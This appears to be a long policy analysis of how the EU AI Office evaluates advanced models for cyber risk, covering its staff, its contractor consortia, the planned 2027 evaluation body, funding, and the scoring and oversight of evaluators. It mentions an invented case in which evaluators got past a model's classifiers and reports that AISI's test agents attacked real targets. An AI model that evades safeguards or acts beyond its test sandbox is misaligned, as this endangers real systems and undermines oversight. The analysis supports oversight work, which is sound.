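After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the Polish MEP Piotr Müller asked how many Commission officials worked on advanced models and whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, replied before August 2026 that the AI Office had more than 140 staff. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office work on AI safety*, reported that over 40 of them worked in its AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the evaluation unit's staff at 36 in late July. The figures of over 40 and 36 may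 come from different dates or counting methods.

The safety unit deals with other risks besides hacking. The AI Office divided large-scale risks into five groups when it hired contractors. If 40 people were spread evenly over those groups, eight would work on cyber offence, and they might have to follow five to fifteen companies. The unit may divide its work differently, and given its staff's backgrounds, the real number working on cyber offence may well be higher.

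The Office has grown more slowly than it planned. In autumn 2025 it had more than 125 staff and intended to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. That would have brought it to about 160. Virkkunen's figure of "more than 140" came months after that deadline, so the Office had probably achieved only about half the planned growth. Fortune reported in August 2026 that the Office was adding 38 more people.

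Transformer described several obstacles to hiring. Recent job postings offered lightly taxed salaries of $55,000 to $120,000 a year, while technical staff at the top AI companies could easily earn more than $1 million. Applications took several months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. Commission staff must be EU citizens, and political pressure to balance nationalities narrowed the choice further. Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the think tank interface, said the pool of European AI talent would be very small even if the Office could hire more people. The posts of head of the safety unit and lead scientific adviser were still vacant, although applications for the adviser's post had closed in December 2024.

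Critics often compare the AI Office with Britain's AISI. In August 2025 AISI had about 250 staff, around 90 of them technical. It started with £100 million, more than twice the AI Office's €46.5 million. It could also pay above the usual civil-service rates and hire people of almost any nationality for many technical posts. At least two AI Office employees moved to AISI in 2025.

The gap in staff available for evaluation is probably wider than the difference in headcount. AISI has no law to enforce, so its staff can concentrate on studying models, while the AI Office must also read Model Reports, handle complaints and prepare legal decisions. But the Office can demand evidence that AISI can only request, and reading a provider's test logs takes far fewer people than building a simulated network.

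Estimates of the staff the EU needs vary widely. In December 2024 the German MEP Axel Voss called for at least 200 people in the compliance and safety units alone. In September 2026 the Czech article *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (AI Founders, 2026) reported that eight think tanks and dozens of experts had asked the Commission to expand the 36-person team to 160 by 2030. It predicted that, until then, the Commission would mostly respond to complaints instead of checking systematically. That is plausible for the AI Act as a whole. But so few companies develop the most advanced models that even a small team could stay in regular contact with all of them, though it would struggle to re-evaluate many of their models itself.

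*The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that complaints about the pace and resourcing of enforcement continued into October. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI safety rules, and he had told Transformer a year earlier that the Office needed more staff. The Institute also donates to Transformer's publisher. Even so, the Office's failure to meet its own recruitment target supports his complaint.

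### What the contractors are to deliver

The AI Office has bought some of the expertise it lacks. In 2025 it invited bids, due by 25 August, for technical help with AI safety. The tender was worth €9.08 million, of which about €2 million was for cyber offence. The money came from the Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for digital technology, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring*.

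The Commission divided the work into six lots, each of which could go to a different contractor. Five concern particular risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- cyber offence
- loss of control
- harmful manipulation
- "sociotechnical" risks, such as the erosion of democratic processes

The remaining lot buys software, cloud infrastructure and methods for testing AI agents, which any of the other teams could need.

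The European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, describes similar tasks for all five risks, though their scope varies. For cyber offence, the tasks would work roughly as follows.

The contractor and the AI Office start with workshops on how a model could contribute to serious harm. They might trace a criminal gang's attack from gaining access to a hospital's network to encrypting patients' records, and ask which steps the gang could not manage without the model. They derive scenarios and thresholds from these workshops. A threshold might be that the model succeeds in half of its attempts at the steps the gang could not manage alone.

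The contractor then builds new tests that only the Commission can see and fits existing public tests into the same framework. Developers can't train a model on a private test, but other researchers can't check its quality. Public tests have the opposite strengths and weaknesses, so it makes sense to use both.

The contractor also writes a standard procedure for assessing risk with these tests and a template for reporting the results, which would make it easier to compare models from different providers. It regularly briefs the AI Office on new models, incidents and ways of drawing out a model's ability, and carries out complex evaluations on request. These may include red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers, and uplift studies, which compare how well people perform a task with and without the model's help. AISI did not do an uplift study when it tested the Astra models on Zero Energy,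 so one would add to the public British results.

The thresholds could be the most valuable of these purchases. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) argued that providers still partly define the key terms of the rules the Office enforces. A provider decides what "safe" means, which evaluation counts as conclusive and when to stop testing, and she says nothing compels it to disclose these as decisions. She therefore proposed a public taxonomy that would reveal such choices without dictating them.

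This somewhat understates what signatories of the Code already have to disclose, because a Model Report must justify the provider's judgement that the risks are acceptable. But two providers can give good justifications based on quite different thresholds. If the AI Office had its own threshold for cyber offence, it could apply the same one to both providers.

### The cyber consortium

In November 2026 Capgemini announced that the AI Office had chosen it to lead a consortium on cyber risk with Wavestone and LNE (Hancock, 2026, *Capgemini soll EU-Projekt zu KI-Risiken führen*). ITPro lists the work as risk modelling, evaluation tools, methods for checking compliance and technical assessments on demand, which closely matches the tender's cyber-offence lot. Neither source gives the contract's value or length, and the signed price may differ from the €2 million in the tender.

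If an experienced specialist costs €200,000 a year including overheads, €2 million pays for ten person-years of work. That is enough for risk modelling and a set of tests, but it would not be enough if the AI Office also wanted several simulated networks as elaborate as Zero Energy, which took five months to build.

The EU announced a cyber contractor more than 14 months after the deadline for bids. At AISI's estimated doubling time of 4.7 months, the length of the hacking tasks that the best models could complete would have grown about eightfold in that time. But work may have started before the announcement, and the trend may not have stayed constant.

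SecureBio (2026) announced on 3 February that it was part of the consortium working on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, nine months before the cyber announcement. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, leads the consortium, and the other members include SaferAI and GovAI. According to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, the group will give the AI Office threat models, benchmarks for particular scenarios and assessments of advanced models.

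For cyber risk, the Office chose two large consultancies and a national laboratory, LNE, instead of AI safety specialists. According to ITPro, the aim is to combine private firms with LNE to produce professional penetration tests and verification methods faster than public bodies could alone. Consultancies can also move experienced penetration testers onto a project at short notice. But a skilled penetration tester does not necessarily know how to find the upper limit of a model's ability, and the ITPro report mentions no earlier evaluations of advanced models by the three partners. The AI Office can judge whether they are able to find that limit only when it sees their first tests.

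### Why the contracts do not create compulsory audits

ITPro also wrote that the consortium begins a process that could lead to mandatory technical audits before companies deploy highly capable models in the EU. It cited no legal basis, and the law described in the tender and the Code does not provide one. The tender is based on Articles 89, 92 and 93 of the AI Act, which allow the AI Office to monitor providers, evaluate their models and require corrective measures. None of these articles requires a provider to get outside approval before releasing a model.

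The Act lets providers evaluate their own advanced models, and only the voluntary Code calls for an outside evaluator. The Brussels Times' *EU action plan targets AI misuse* reports that the Act requires these models to be evaluated before companies place them on the market, which is easily misread as a requirement for outside evaluation. A contract between the Commission and consultants can't make outside audits compulsory, so that would probably need new legislation.

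The contracts could still influence what providers do before release. If the AI Office applies the consortium's thresholds when it reads Model Reports, a sensible provider will want to know in advance how its model compares with them. It might hire an evaluator that uses similar methods, though no rule requires it to. A provider could also decline to hire one and defend its own tests, which it could not do if audits were compulsory.

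### The body planned for 2027

The European Commission announced the evaluation capacity on 7 July 2026 in its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The plan sets out what the Commission intends to do, but it does not establish the body or give it any powers.

In section 2.2 of the plan, the Commission describes external evaluation as an emerging best practice, similar to practice in other risky industries. It notes that most of the leading organisations that evaluate models before release are based outside the EU, and considers it urgent to have some of this expertise and infrastructure within the EU. It therefore promises a dedicated call to establish "an EU evaluation capacity for AI models that must include cybersecurity". The Commission says this capacity may also cover other risks, such as those from biotechnology.

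The new body would evaluate what a model can do and whether the provider's safeguards work. A provider could use the results to decide what to fix before release and to support its claim that it complies with the Act and the Code. The Commission calls this "a European choice" of evaluator, so a provider could presumably still go to METR, AISI or a commercial firm.

The AI Office would benefit too. In a footnote, the European Commission says that the outside reports attached to Model Reports will support the Office's regulatory work. The Commission also expects the evaluation capacity to provide early warnings of risks.

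According to another footnote, the capacity "will not be a conformity assessment body", meaning an organisation that formally assesses whether a product meets legal requirements. The AI Office could accept or question a favourable report from the new evaluator as evidence. The report would not authorise a provider to release a model, and the provider would not need one to do so.

The Commission gives no budget, staff numbers or legal form for the capacity in section 2.2. It could be a new institute, a consortium of existing laboratories or a long-term contract. A call suggests that the Commission wants to choose among outside applicants, but the Commission does not say whether they must be public, non-profit or European-owned.

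The 2027 date is also ambiguous. In its list of key actions, the Commission says it will support establishing the capacity and gives the year 2027. The Brussels Times reported that the Commission expects the body to be operational that year. If a consortium signed a contract in December 2027, that would arguably fit the first description but not the second.

### No sign yet of the call

No published call for the capacity has turned up. The page for the European Commission's *EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence*, last updated on 24 November 2026, mentions no open call, budget, legal form or eligibility rules.

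The European Commission's page of Digital Europe programmes, last updated in August, lists three cybersecurity calls running from 1 September 2026 to 14 January 2027. They cover technologies with both civilian and military uses, compliance with EU legislation, and the network of national cybersecurity centres. CADE's *EU cybersecurity centre opens €96 million funding call* reports that €20 million will help organisations build their cybersecurity and comply with several laws, including the AI Act. This money is for organisations that must comply, not for an independent evaluator of AI models. A call for the evaluation capacity could still appear under another programme, such as Horizon Europe, the EU's research fund.

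The earlier tender gives some idea of how long the next step might take. If the Commission set a deadline of 31 March 2027 for bids and then moved as fast as it did with SecureBio's consortium, the winner would announce its role in September 2027. If it moved as slowly as it did with the cyber consortium, the announcement would come in June 2028. A body that starts from an existing laboratory could begin work soon afterwards, but a new one would first have to hire people and build secure facilities. Evaluations could therefore start in 2027, but not if the procurement takes as long as the cyber lot did.

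### A separate platform for defenders

The same Action Plan promises a secure testing platform from ENISA and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service. The platform is meant to help banks, hospitals, power companies and public authorities find out how well AI models perform defensive work, such as scanning software for flaws, repairing them and responding to attacks.

Participants will use their own model access and tools, pay their own costs and take responsibility for their methods. ENISA will decide who may use the platform and will combine the results. The platform will also offer simulations of critical infrastructure. Where possible, ENISA and the Joint Research Centre will adapt existing simulations, some of which companies may contribute. The European Commission set a target of the fourth quarter of 2026 for the platform, and says in the plan that the platform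 is not meant for checking whether general-purpose models comply with the AI Act.

A hospital might learn on the platform that a model finds eight of ten flaws in a copy of the hospital's patient-record system. This is good news for the hospital, but an evaluator of cyber risk would take the same result as a reason to ask what criminals could do with the model. The hospital also needs results for the version it can buy, while the evaluator needs a version without safeguards.

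The European Commission says the two kinds of testing require different skills and resources. This seems slightly overstated for the simulated networks, which are expensive to build and could be used for both. The difference in access is more fundamental. Because participants use their own accounts, the platform would normally show only what ordinary or approved customers can get a model to do.

### One evaluator with two clients

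The least settled part of the plan is how the 2027 body could serve both providers and the AI Office. In the invented Kestrel example described earlier, an outside evaluator got past the model's classifiers in two days. If the European body had found this weakness, Kestrel's provider would probably want to fix it quietly, while the AI Office would want to know at once.

Under the route the Commission describes, the provider passes the report to the AI Office, perhaps not until release day or later, and subject to any confidentiality clause. Direct early warnings from the evaluator would be faster, but the Commission does not say who would receive them, how serious a finding would have to be to warrant one, or whether the evaluator could send one without the provider's consent.

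If the European body is allowed to warn the AI Office directly, some providers will have a reason to avoid it. Suppose ten providers each need an evaluator, and two suspect that their models have an embarrassing weakness. If those two hire evaluators that report only to their clients, the European body will examine eight sound models and have nothing to warn about. The AI Office could mistake the lack of warnings for evidence that the whole market is sound.

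If the body may not warn the Office, providers will be more willing to use it, but the Office will learn little more from it than from any other evaluator. The European body's report might be more rigorous, but it would still reach the Office through the company being examined.

The conflict could also limit how the Commission uses the body for its own evaluations under Article 92. The Commission must weigh experts' recent contracts with AI providers, and an evaluator that normally works for providers would nearly always have some. The Commission could decide that these contracts don't matter, but if it asked the body to re-examine a model the body had already passed, the body would be checking its own work.

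The AI Office also plans to score evaluators, which could be awkward for the new body. The European Commission says it discussed the criteria with experts from 19 organisations on 15 July 2026, eight days after publishing the Action Plan, and that the experts asked it to clarify how it would score financial and managerial independence. The new body may score poorly if it depends on providers' fees, but if the Commission pays for it, the AI Office will be grading an organisation that the Commission set up. The Commission has also left open who should grade embedded evaluators, and asked experts whether a regulator such as the AI Office could do it.

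Capgemini and its partners are to develop tests that only the Commission can see. If one of them also joined the 2027 body, it would know the regulator's tests while working for the companies those tests are meant to examine. The call's eligibility rules will have to permit or prohibit this.

The plan could still work. Every evaluator that a provider hires under the Code has the same conflict of interest, as does a financial auditor. A publicly funded evaluator might be bolder than a private one, since it could survive the loss of a client. Whether the European body could do the same depends on how it is paid and governed, which the Commission has yet to settle.

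### Does Europe need its own evaluator?

In spring 2026, Britain had test results for Mythos Preview and most European authorities had none. Germany's BSI couldn't test the model because Anthropic had not given it the necessary access. Britain's lead seems to support the Commission's case for a European evaluator, but even one with excellent staff would have needed a contract or a good relationship with Anthropic to test the model. AISI had years of experience with several developers, and a new body will need time to build up anything similar.

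The European Commission also believes that Europe could lead in evaluating models for cybersecurity because it has top specialists. This argument is more convincing for designing realistic attacks than for drawing out an unreleased model's full capabilities, which requires frequent work with such models. The Commission's more general argument is about sovereignty, because companies outside Europe largely decide who may use the most capable models, through processes it considers opaque. A European evaluator would make the EU less dependent on foreign evaluators, but the EU would still depend on foreign companies for models to evaluate.

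The shortage of evaluators is a better argument. In the earlier example of a provider's failed search, the chance that all five qualified evaluators declined a reasonable offer was about 8%. Adding a sixth evaluator who was equally likely to decline would reduce this to about 5%. Adding a European body that had to accept every reasonable offer would reduce it to zero, and the Code's exception for failed searches would then rarely apply. The Commission has not proposed such a duty, and the body would need enough staff to meet the demand.

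Finding that staff may be the hardest part. The AI Office, its contractors and the new body would all be looking for people who understand both hacking and advanced models. If Pal is right that there are few such Europeans, a body that recruits from the AI Office would add less to Europe's total capacity than its headcount suggests. It could add more by attracting Europeans back from London or the United States, or by hiring people of other nationalities if its legal form allows.

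The other serious doubt is whether the new body would have enough access to models. The Commission's plan gives it no right of its own to examine them. Under the Code, a provider that hires the body must give it adequate access, and the Commission could use its own powers if it appointed the body as an expert. Otherwise the body would depend on invitations. Martino Lena mentions a Hungarian idea to place EU safety teams inside the leading AI companies, which could give evaluators much closer access, but this too is only a proposal.

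The European Blueprint for access to advanced cyber models, another part of the Action Plan, will not fill this gap. ENISA and the Commission intend it as guidance on how providers can give European organisations access for defensive purposes. It will include contingency measures in case a provider or a foreign government withdraws access, but it will not impose new obligations on providers. A provider that already works with AISI or METR could therefore ignore the European body, unless that body is quicker, better or more useful in dealing with the AI Office.

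## How an independent evaluation body could be staffed, paid and governed

The Commission has not said how large its 2027 evaluation capacity will be, who will pay for it or who will check its work. Existing evaluators and regulators in other industries have tried several arrangements, though few fit AI exactly.

### Staff for the busy months

If a body evaluates 12 model releases a year for cyber risk, and each evaluation takes six people four weeks, the work comes to 12 × 6 × 4 = 288 person-weeks a year. About 6.5 full-time staff, each working 44 weeks a year, could do it if the releases came at regular intervals.

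The releases probably won't be evenly spaced. If three companies release models in the same month, the body needs 18 people at once. Even if each of the 12 releases were equally likely to fall in any month, the chance of at least one month with three or more would be about 69%. Companies also hurry to respond to a rival's launch, which makes such months more likely.

A body with six evaluators could test the three models in turn, but the third company would wait eight weeks for its evaluation to start. That is about half the estimated 110 days between major models. The company would probably hire someone else, or release the model and argue that it could not find an evaluator in time.

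A body with 18 permanent evaluators could start all three at once, and release evaluations would take only 36% of their time over the year. They could use much of the rest to build harder tests. If a new simulated network took eight people 20 weeks, building two a year would take 320 person-weeks, more than all 12 evaluations together. The figure of 6.5 posts therefore understates the staff a useful body would need, because it covers only running existing tests.

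Four weeks is also longer than developers usually allow. AEF-1, the evaluators' voluntary standard, says that independent evaluations often need at least 20 business days. NPR reported that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test GPT-6 Astra's biology skills but gave it four, after SecureBio had already narrowed its assessment. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, said that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

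Six people working for 20 days provide 120 person-days. To do the same work in four days, the body would need 30 people, and extra staff can't fully make up for a late start. GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours, so a team that wanted to study one run before improving its tools for the next could complete only two in four days. A body that expects two weeks' notice also can't recruit for each release.

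### Finding and keeping specialists

A team of six might consist of two penetration testers, two elicitation specialists, a statistician and an engineer for secure infrastructure. The penetration testers design realistic attacks and judge whether a successful one would work outside the laboratory. The elicitation specialists build the model's tools and prompts. The statistician decides how many runs the team needs before it can report a failure with any confidence. The engineer keeps the model away from real systems, which is important because AISI's own test agents attacked real targets in July 2026.

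One statistician could perhaps serve three teams in a busy month. The engineers would be harder to share, because someone has to watch each team's runs and be ready to stop them.

Recruiting evaluators is difficult because the top AI companies pay far more than the AI Office does. Paying a body of 18 evaluators $1 million each would cost only $18 million a year. Public pay scales are a bigger obstacle than the total cost, since they seldom let a young specialist earn more than the head of the organisation. AISI can exceed civil-service rates but still can't match the companies, so it relies partly on people who prefer public work and may lose them when their circumstances change.

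Some staff would also need security clearances, because the best information about real attacks is often secret. AISI can ask Britain's NCSC to review its simulated networks. An EU body's arrangements would be less convenient, because it would have to deal with several national authorities to get clearances. It could limit clearances to the people who handle intelligence and let everyone else work on tests that don't contain any. However, if only four of its 18 evaluators had clearance, it could not put two cleared evaluators on each of three teams.

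Secondment, in which another organisation lends staff for a fixed period, could help the European body in busy months. Uuk reports that Virkkunen called in autumn 2026 for closer cooperation among national AI safety organisations, and the British and American institutes have already tested models together. But a major release keeps all the national institutes busy at the same time, so they may have nobody to lend when the European body most needs help. Consultancies can spare penetration testers more easily. Developers employ the best elicitation specialists, but someone on loan from OpenAI would have a conflict of interest when judging a competitor's model, because they would later return to OpenAI.

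A cooling-off period requires people to wait between working for a developer and evaluating its models. Brundage and colleagues want one in both directions, so that evaluators also have to wait before joining a company they have examined. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) note in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that specialists who leave AI companies often own shares they can't sell for some time. A year's wait would not remove this financial interest. Barring an evaluator with OpenAI shares from evaluating OpenAI's models would not be enough either, because she might also gain from a harsh report on an Anthropic model.

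Waiting periods make recruitment harder unless the body pays for them. If three of its 18 evaluators left for industry each year and it paid each of them a year's salary while they waited, its wage bill would rise by about 17%. That seems a reasonable price for keeping evaluators from seeking jobs with the companies they are reporting on.

European bodies may also have to balance nationalities. For the AI Office's 60-member scientific panel, the European Commission (2025) sought one to three experts from each member state, as long as suitable candidates applied and the panel still covered the necessary fields. Zenner (2025), who works for the MEP Axel Voss, objected in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* that member states had pressed for this rule and that at least some were too small to be sure of having a suitable expert. Zenner also complained that earlier European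 expert groups had contained too many generalists. Balancing nationalities may be tolerable on a panel of 60 advisers, but on a team of six, choosing one person mainly for nationality could leave nobody to secure the network.

### Who pays

| Source of money | Working example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fee from the developer | Accenture's work at Anthropic | The developer can take its business elsewhere |
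| Pooled levy | The PCAOB, which oversees US auditors | A few large contributors may have too much influence |
| Public budget | AISI | The government can change the evaluator's priorities or cut its budget |
| Philanthropy | METR | Donations are uncertain |
| Insurers | German boiler inspection in the 1860s | Insurers care only about losses they have to cover |

Having developers pay the evaluator a fee is the simplest arrangement and the easiest to start, since it needs no legislation and the funding grows with demand. Brundage and colleagues want standardised terms of engagement, so that companies cannot shop for a lenient auditor, and public disclosure of financial ties. These measures would help, but the evaluator would still depend on the developer to hire it again.

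METR and AISI both avoid fees from developers, in different ways. According to NPR, METR says it accepts no payment from AI companies or their employees. Excluding employees is sensible because many are rich enough to be major donors. METR therefore depends on other donors, and Koivula and Tlaie consider donations too unpredictable and too small to support the whole field.

Taxpayers fund AISI. The British government set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, inside its science and technology department. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on serious risks with security implications, not on bias or freedom of speech. This was a legitimate decision for an elected government, and it may have helped the institute's cyber work. It also shows how easily a minister can change which risks a public institute examines.

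AISI and METR both rely on developers for early access to models, so neither is fully independent of them. If a company objects to a report, AISI's budget protects it better than donations protect METR, but the company could still refuse to give either of them its next model.

Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, argue that such a body needs independence from states as well as from industry. The UN panel named its donors, three governments and a private fund, but didn't disclose how much they gave or any conditions attached. Tucker and colleagues argue that readers can't tell from a list of donors how the panel limits their influence, though they stress that this is not evidence of capture. A publicly funded evaluator could reduce the same doubt by publishing its budget, the conditions attached to it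 and any request from a minister to change a report.

#### The proposed assessment fund

Koivula and Tlaie propose that developers pay into a common AI Assessment Fund. Each might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, so a company that spent $20 billion would pay $10 million. In July 2025, they estimated that the top companies would each pay about $10 million to $50 million, which they compared to the average audit fees of S&P 500 companies.

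The fund, not the developer, would choose and pay the evaluators. An independent non-profit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society. It would decide which evaluators qualify, based on their red-teaming experience and internal security, and would maintain a list of approved methods. Evaluators would rotate after a set period. They would have a protected way to report interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

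There is some field evidence for this design from Gujarat, where pollution auditors reported more honestly once a central fund paid them and factories no longer chose them. But the researchers there also had other people repeat a fifth of the readings. The closest equivalent in Koivula and Tlaie's proposal is a general call for the "four-eyes principle", under which a second person reviews the work.

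Unequal contributions would also make the fund more dependent on its largest contributor. Suppose five companies paid $10 million, $10 million, $20 million, $30 million and $50 million. If the largest contributor left after a critical report, the fund would lose 42% of its income. Koivula and Tlaie would start with the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, and do not propose a law requiring companies to stay.

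Capital spending is also an awkward basis for the levy, because a developer that rents computing power from a cloud company may have little capital spending, even if its models are among the most dangerous. The formula would have to include rented computing power to treat that developer the same as one that builds its own data centres.

A compulsory levy would stop companies from leaving the scheme. US law makes listed companies and brokers fund the PCAOB, and the EU charges very large online platforms a yearly supervision fee, capped at 0.05% of their worldwide net income. The EU would need a different basis for AI, because a developer that made a loss would pay nothing under that formula. A statutory levy on computing power, paid to the evaluator in a budget fixed for several years, would probably best protect the evaluator from pressure by both developers and ministers. Legislators would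 first have to pass a law to create it.

#### What insurers could add

Koivula and Tlaie take their historical model from German boiler inspection. After a boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association that inspected and insured boilers and grew into the first of the TÜV inspection companies. The association would lose money if its inspectors missed a crack in a boiler it insured, which gave it a direct incentive to be accurate that few evaluators of AI models have.

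Hacking losses are harder to insure than boiler explosions because many can happen at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 boilers, each with a 1% chance of exploding in a given year. It can expect about ten claims and will rarely face many more. Now suppose it covers 1,000 hospitals that use software with the same flaw, and there is a 1% chance that someone uses a model to exploit it everywhere that year. The average is still ten claims a year, but the insurer would have to be able to pay all 1,000 at once.

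The boiler's owner also bore much of the loss, whereas a developer may owe nothing to a hospital that criminals attack using the developer's model. Koivula and Tlaie therefore say that insurance needs robust liability laws to work. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide on insurers' requests to exclude AI risks, and to require the developers they buy from to have explicit coverage. Until then, insurers can usefully contribute extra money and questions, but they probably can't be the main funders of cyber evaluation.

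### Scoring competence and independence

The AI Office will need a way to judge how much weight to give an evaluation body's reports, however the body is funded. On 21 October 2026, the European Commission published the Office's report on its July workshop, where the Office had presented a proposal for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence from the provider.

The participants generally liked the proposal but had questions and concerns and suggested clarifications. The Office responded at the workshop and in the written report.

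How the scores are combined could matter as much as the criteria. The following scores are invented and run from 0 to 10:

| Evaluator | Competence | Independence | Equal weights | Competence counts for 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm that works for several developers | 9 | 4 | 6.5 | 7.5 |
| University laboratory | 6 | 8 | 7.0 | 6.6 |
| New public body | 3 | 10 | 6.5 | 5.1 |

The university laboratory ranks first if independence and competence have equal weights, and the firm ranks first if competence counts for 70%. If an evaluator needed at least 5 on both measures, only the laboratory would qualify. For cyber risk, a minimum on each measure seems better than an average, because independence can't make up for a lack of skill. An honest team that doesn't know how to get the best out of a dangerous model may report that it failed the test tasks when it could have done them.

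A single independence score also fails to show that an evaluator may be more independent of one provider than of another. Accenture has a joint business group with Anthropic, which matters much more when Accenture evaluates a Claude model than when it evaluates one from Mistral. The Office would learn more by scoring each evaluator separately for each provider, though this would take more work and the scores would change with every new contract.

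Scoring evaluators on their track record is also a problem, because they get experience with unreleased models mainly when developers invite them. A score that rewards this experience may indirectly reward good relations with developers, and it would put newcomers at a disadvantage. The Office chose the workshop's participants for their experience of evaluating advanced models or their influential work on AI governance. This was a reasonable way to find people who understand the subject, but some of them will probably be among those it scores. The European Commission is now considering embedded evaluators, and has asked how to count their confidential work and whether they should have their own public qualification tiers.

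Public scores would let providers compare evaluators and let evaluators challenge mistakes, but evaluators could also change their practices just to score well. The Office has spoken only of developing and communicating "(parts of)" the system. It should at least publish any minimum requirements, because providers and evaluators can't plan for a standard they don't know.

The scores would apply to evaluators whom providers hire. The European Commission has different rules for its scientific panel and for the experts it may appoint under Article 92:

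| Role | Treatment of ties to providers |
|---|---|
| Evaluator hired by a provider | The AI Office plans to score independence |
| Member of the scientific panel | No job or contract with an AI provider, from application to the end of the term |
| Expert appointed by the Commission | The Commission weighs shared ownership, managers, staff, resources and contracts |

The panel's rule is the strictest and the easiest to apply. It covers providers of any AI system, not only those of the most advanced models, so it could exclude a security specialist who advises an ordinary software company. The rule for appointed experts allows more judgement. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* describes a draft under which these experts would also have to remain independent throughout their appointment. In its comments on the draft, the Future of Life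 Institute (2026) recommended stronger criteria for the experts' independence and competence.

### Who checks the evaluators

An organisation that scores well can still do a bad evaluation. Brundage and colleagues propose several further checks. Developers, philanthropists, investors and insurers would fund public studies of how good audits are. An accreditation programme would have different tiers and special endorsements, so a firm might qualify to evaluate cyber risk but not biological risk. A non-profit overseer modelled on the PCAOB could revoke an evaluator's accreditation, and the government would have final approval of the overseer's standards.

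Accreditation is the quickest of these to introduce, but it mostly shows what an evaluator can do in general. The Pentagon, for example, could not be sure of the quality of the assessors accredited under its programme for defence contractors. An overseer that inspects completed evaluations would find out more. Repeating one in five of the 12 evaluations in the staffing example would take about 58 person-weeks a year, or 1.3 posts.

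That is cheap, but the overseer would have to find inspectors who understand hacking and advanced models as well as the evaluators do, and they would come from the same small pool. For the first few years, it may be better for evaluators from different countries to check one another's work, with the overseer choosing the cases. Evaluators may be too harsh on rivals or too lenient with friends, so the overseer would still need a few experts of its own to settle disagreements.

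Liability would give evaluators another reason to be careful. An evaluator can cause harm by clearing a dangerous model or by letting a model attack real systems during a test. A company whose network is damaged in a test can point to a specific act, but it would be much harder to prove that a hospital was harmed because an evaluator missed something six months earlier. A government could cover compensation owed by a public institute, while a small non-profit might have to close. Any protection from liability for evaluators who follow good practice should therefore still require them to insure against damage from their tests, because otherwise the victims would have to pay for it.

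#### American approaches

California legislators introduced two bills in 2025 that show different ways to oversee private evaluators. In its original form, SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary, but developers would have had a strong reason to seek it, because it would have given them a defence against certain lawsuits over injury or property damage. However, competing certifiers might have attracted clients by setting looser requirements, and people harmed by a certified model would have found it harder to win in court. The attorney general's power to withdraw approval would have been the main protection against lax certifiers.

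AB 1405, a more modest bill, would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency before carrying out audits that state law requires, and would have let the public report misconduct. A register makes it easier to find out who an auditor is and whether anyone has complained about them, but it doesn't show whether they can get past a classifier or know how many runs a test needs.

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The accord relies on pledges from developers and does not create a licensing system. NPR reported that the companies pledged to monitor their systems' capabilities and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to have an outside auditor or evaluator assess their safety practices. The Associated Press reported that the accord also covers internal controls and a board committee, and that President Trump intended to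 name someone to oversee the accord.

The accord could reach the largest developers much sooner than a law, but it is voluntary and a court could not enforce it. A company could meet the pledge by hiring a friendly consultancy for a week instead of a capable evaluator for a year. The accord leaves the choice of evaluator to the developer, whereas SB 813 would have given the state a say in that choice and AB 1405 would have given the state a list of evaluators.

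Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting non-profit AI Futures Project, told NPR that companies have all the bargaining power and that the law should require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. NPR added that no such law existed at the time. A legal requirement would help most with time and access, where evaluators now have to accept what companies offer. It would not help with the shortage of people to do the evaluations, and might worsen it for a year or two.

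### Four forms for an evaluation body

| Form | Access | Speed | Independence | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public institute, such as AISI | Voluntary, unless a law says otherwise | Fast, if it can set its own pay | Good from developers, weaker from ministers | To ministers and parliament |
| EU agency, such as ENISA | A law could guarantee it | Slow to create and to change | Good, though member states may want influence | To EU institutions and courts |
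| Contracted consortium, such as Capgemini's | Through the Commission's powers, when it works for the Commission | Quick to start once the contract exists | Depends on the partners' other clients | To the Commission, under the contract |
| Licensed market, as in financial audit | Negotiated, unless the licence law sets terms | Can grow with demand | Weak if developers choose | To the licensing body and, if liable, to those harmed |

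AISI, a public institute, has the best record so far in cyber evaluation. It built The Last Ones and Zero Energy, tested models before release and published awkward findings, including some about itself. It also works with its counterparts abroad on common methods, which a private competitor might prefer to keep to itself. But AISI cannot force developers to hand over models. When OpenAI changed GPT-5.5's safeguards, AISI could not properly test the final version.

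An EU agency could have that power if its founding law granted it. A single government would also find it harder to redirect or close the agency. But the EU usually needs new legislation to create an agency, and member states would argue over its location, its leadership and perhaps the nationalities of its staff. An agency would therefore be a poor choice for an evaluator that needs to be running in 2027, though a sensible one for a permanent evaluator in the 2030s.

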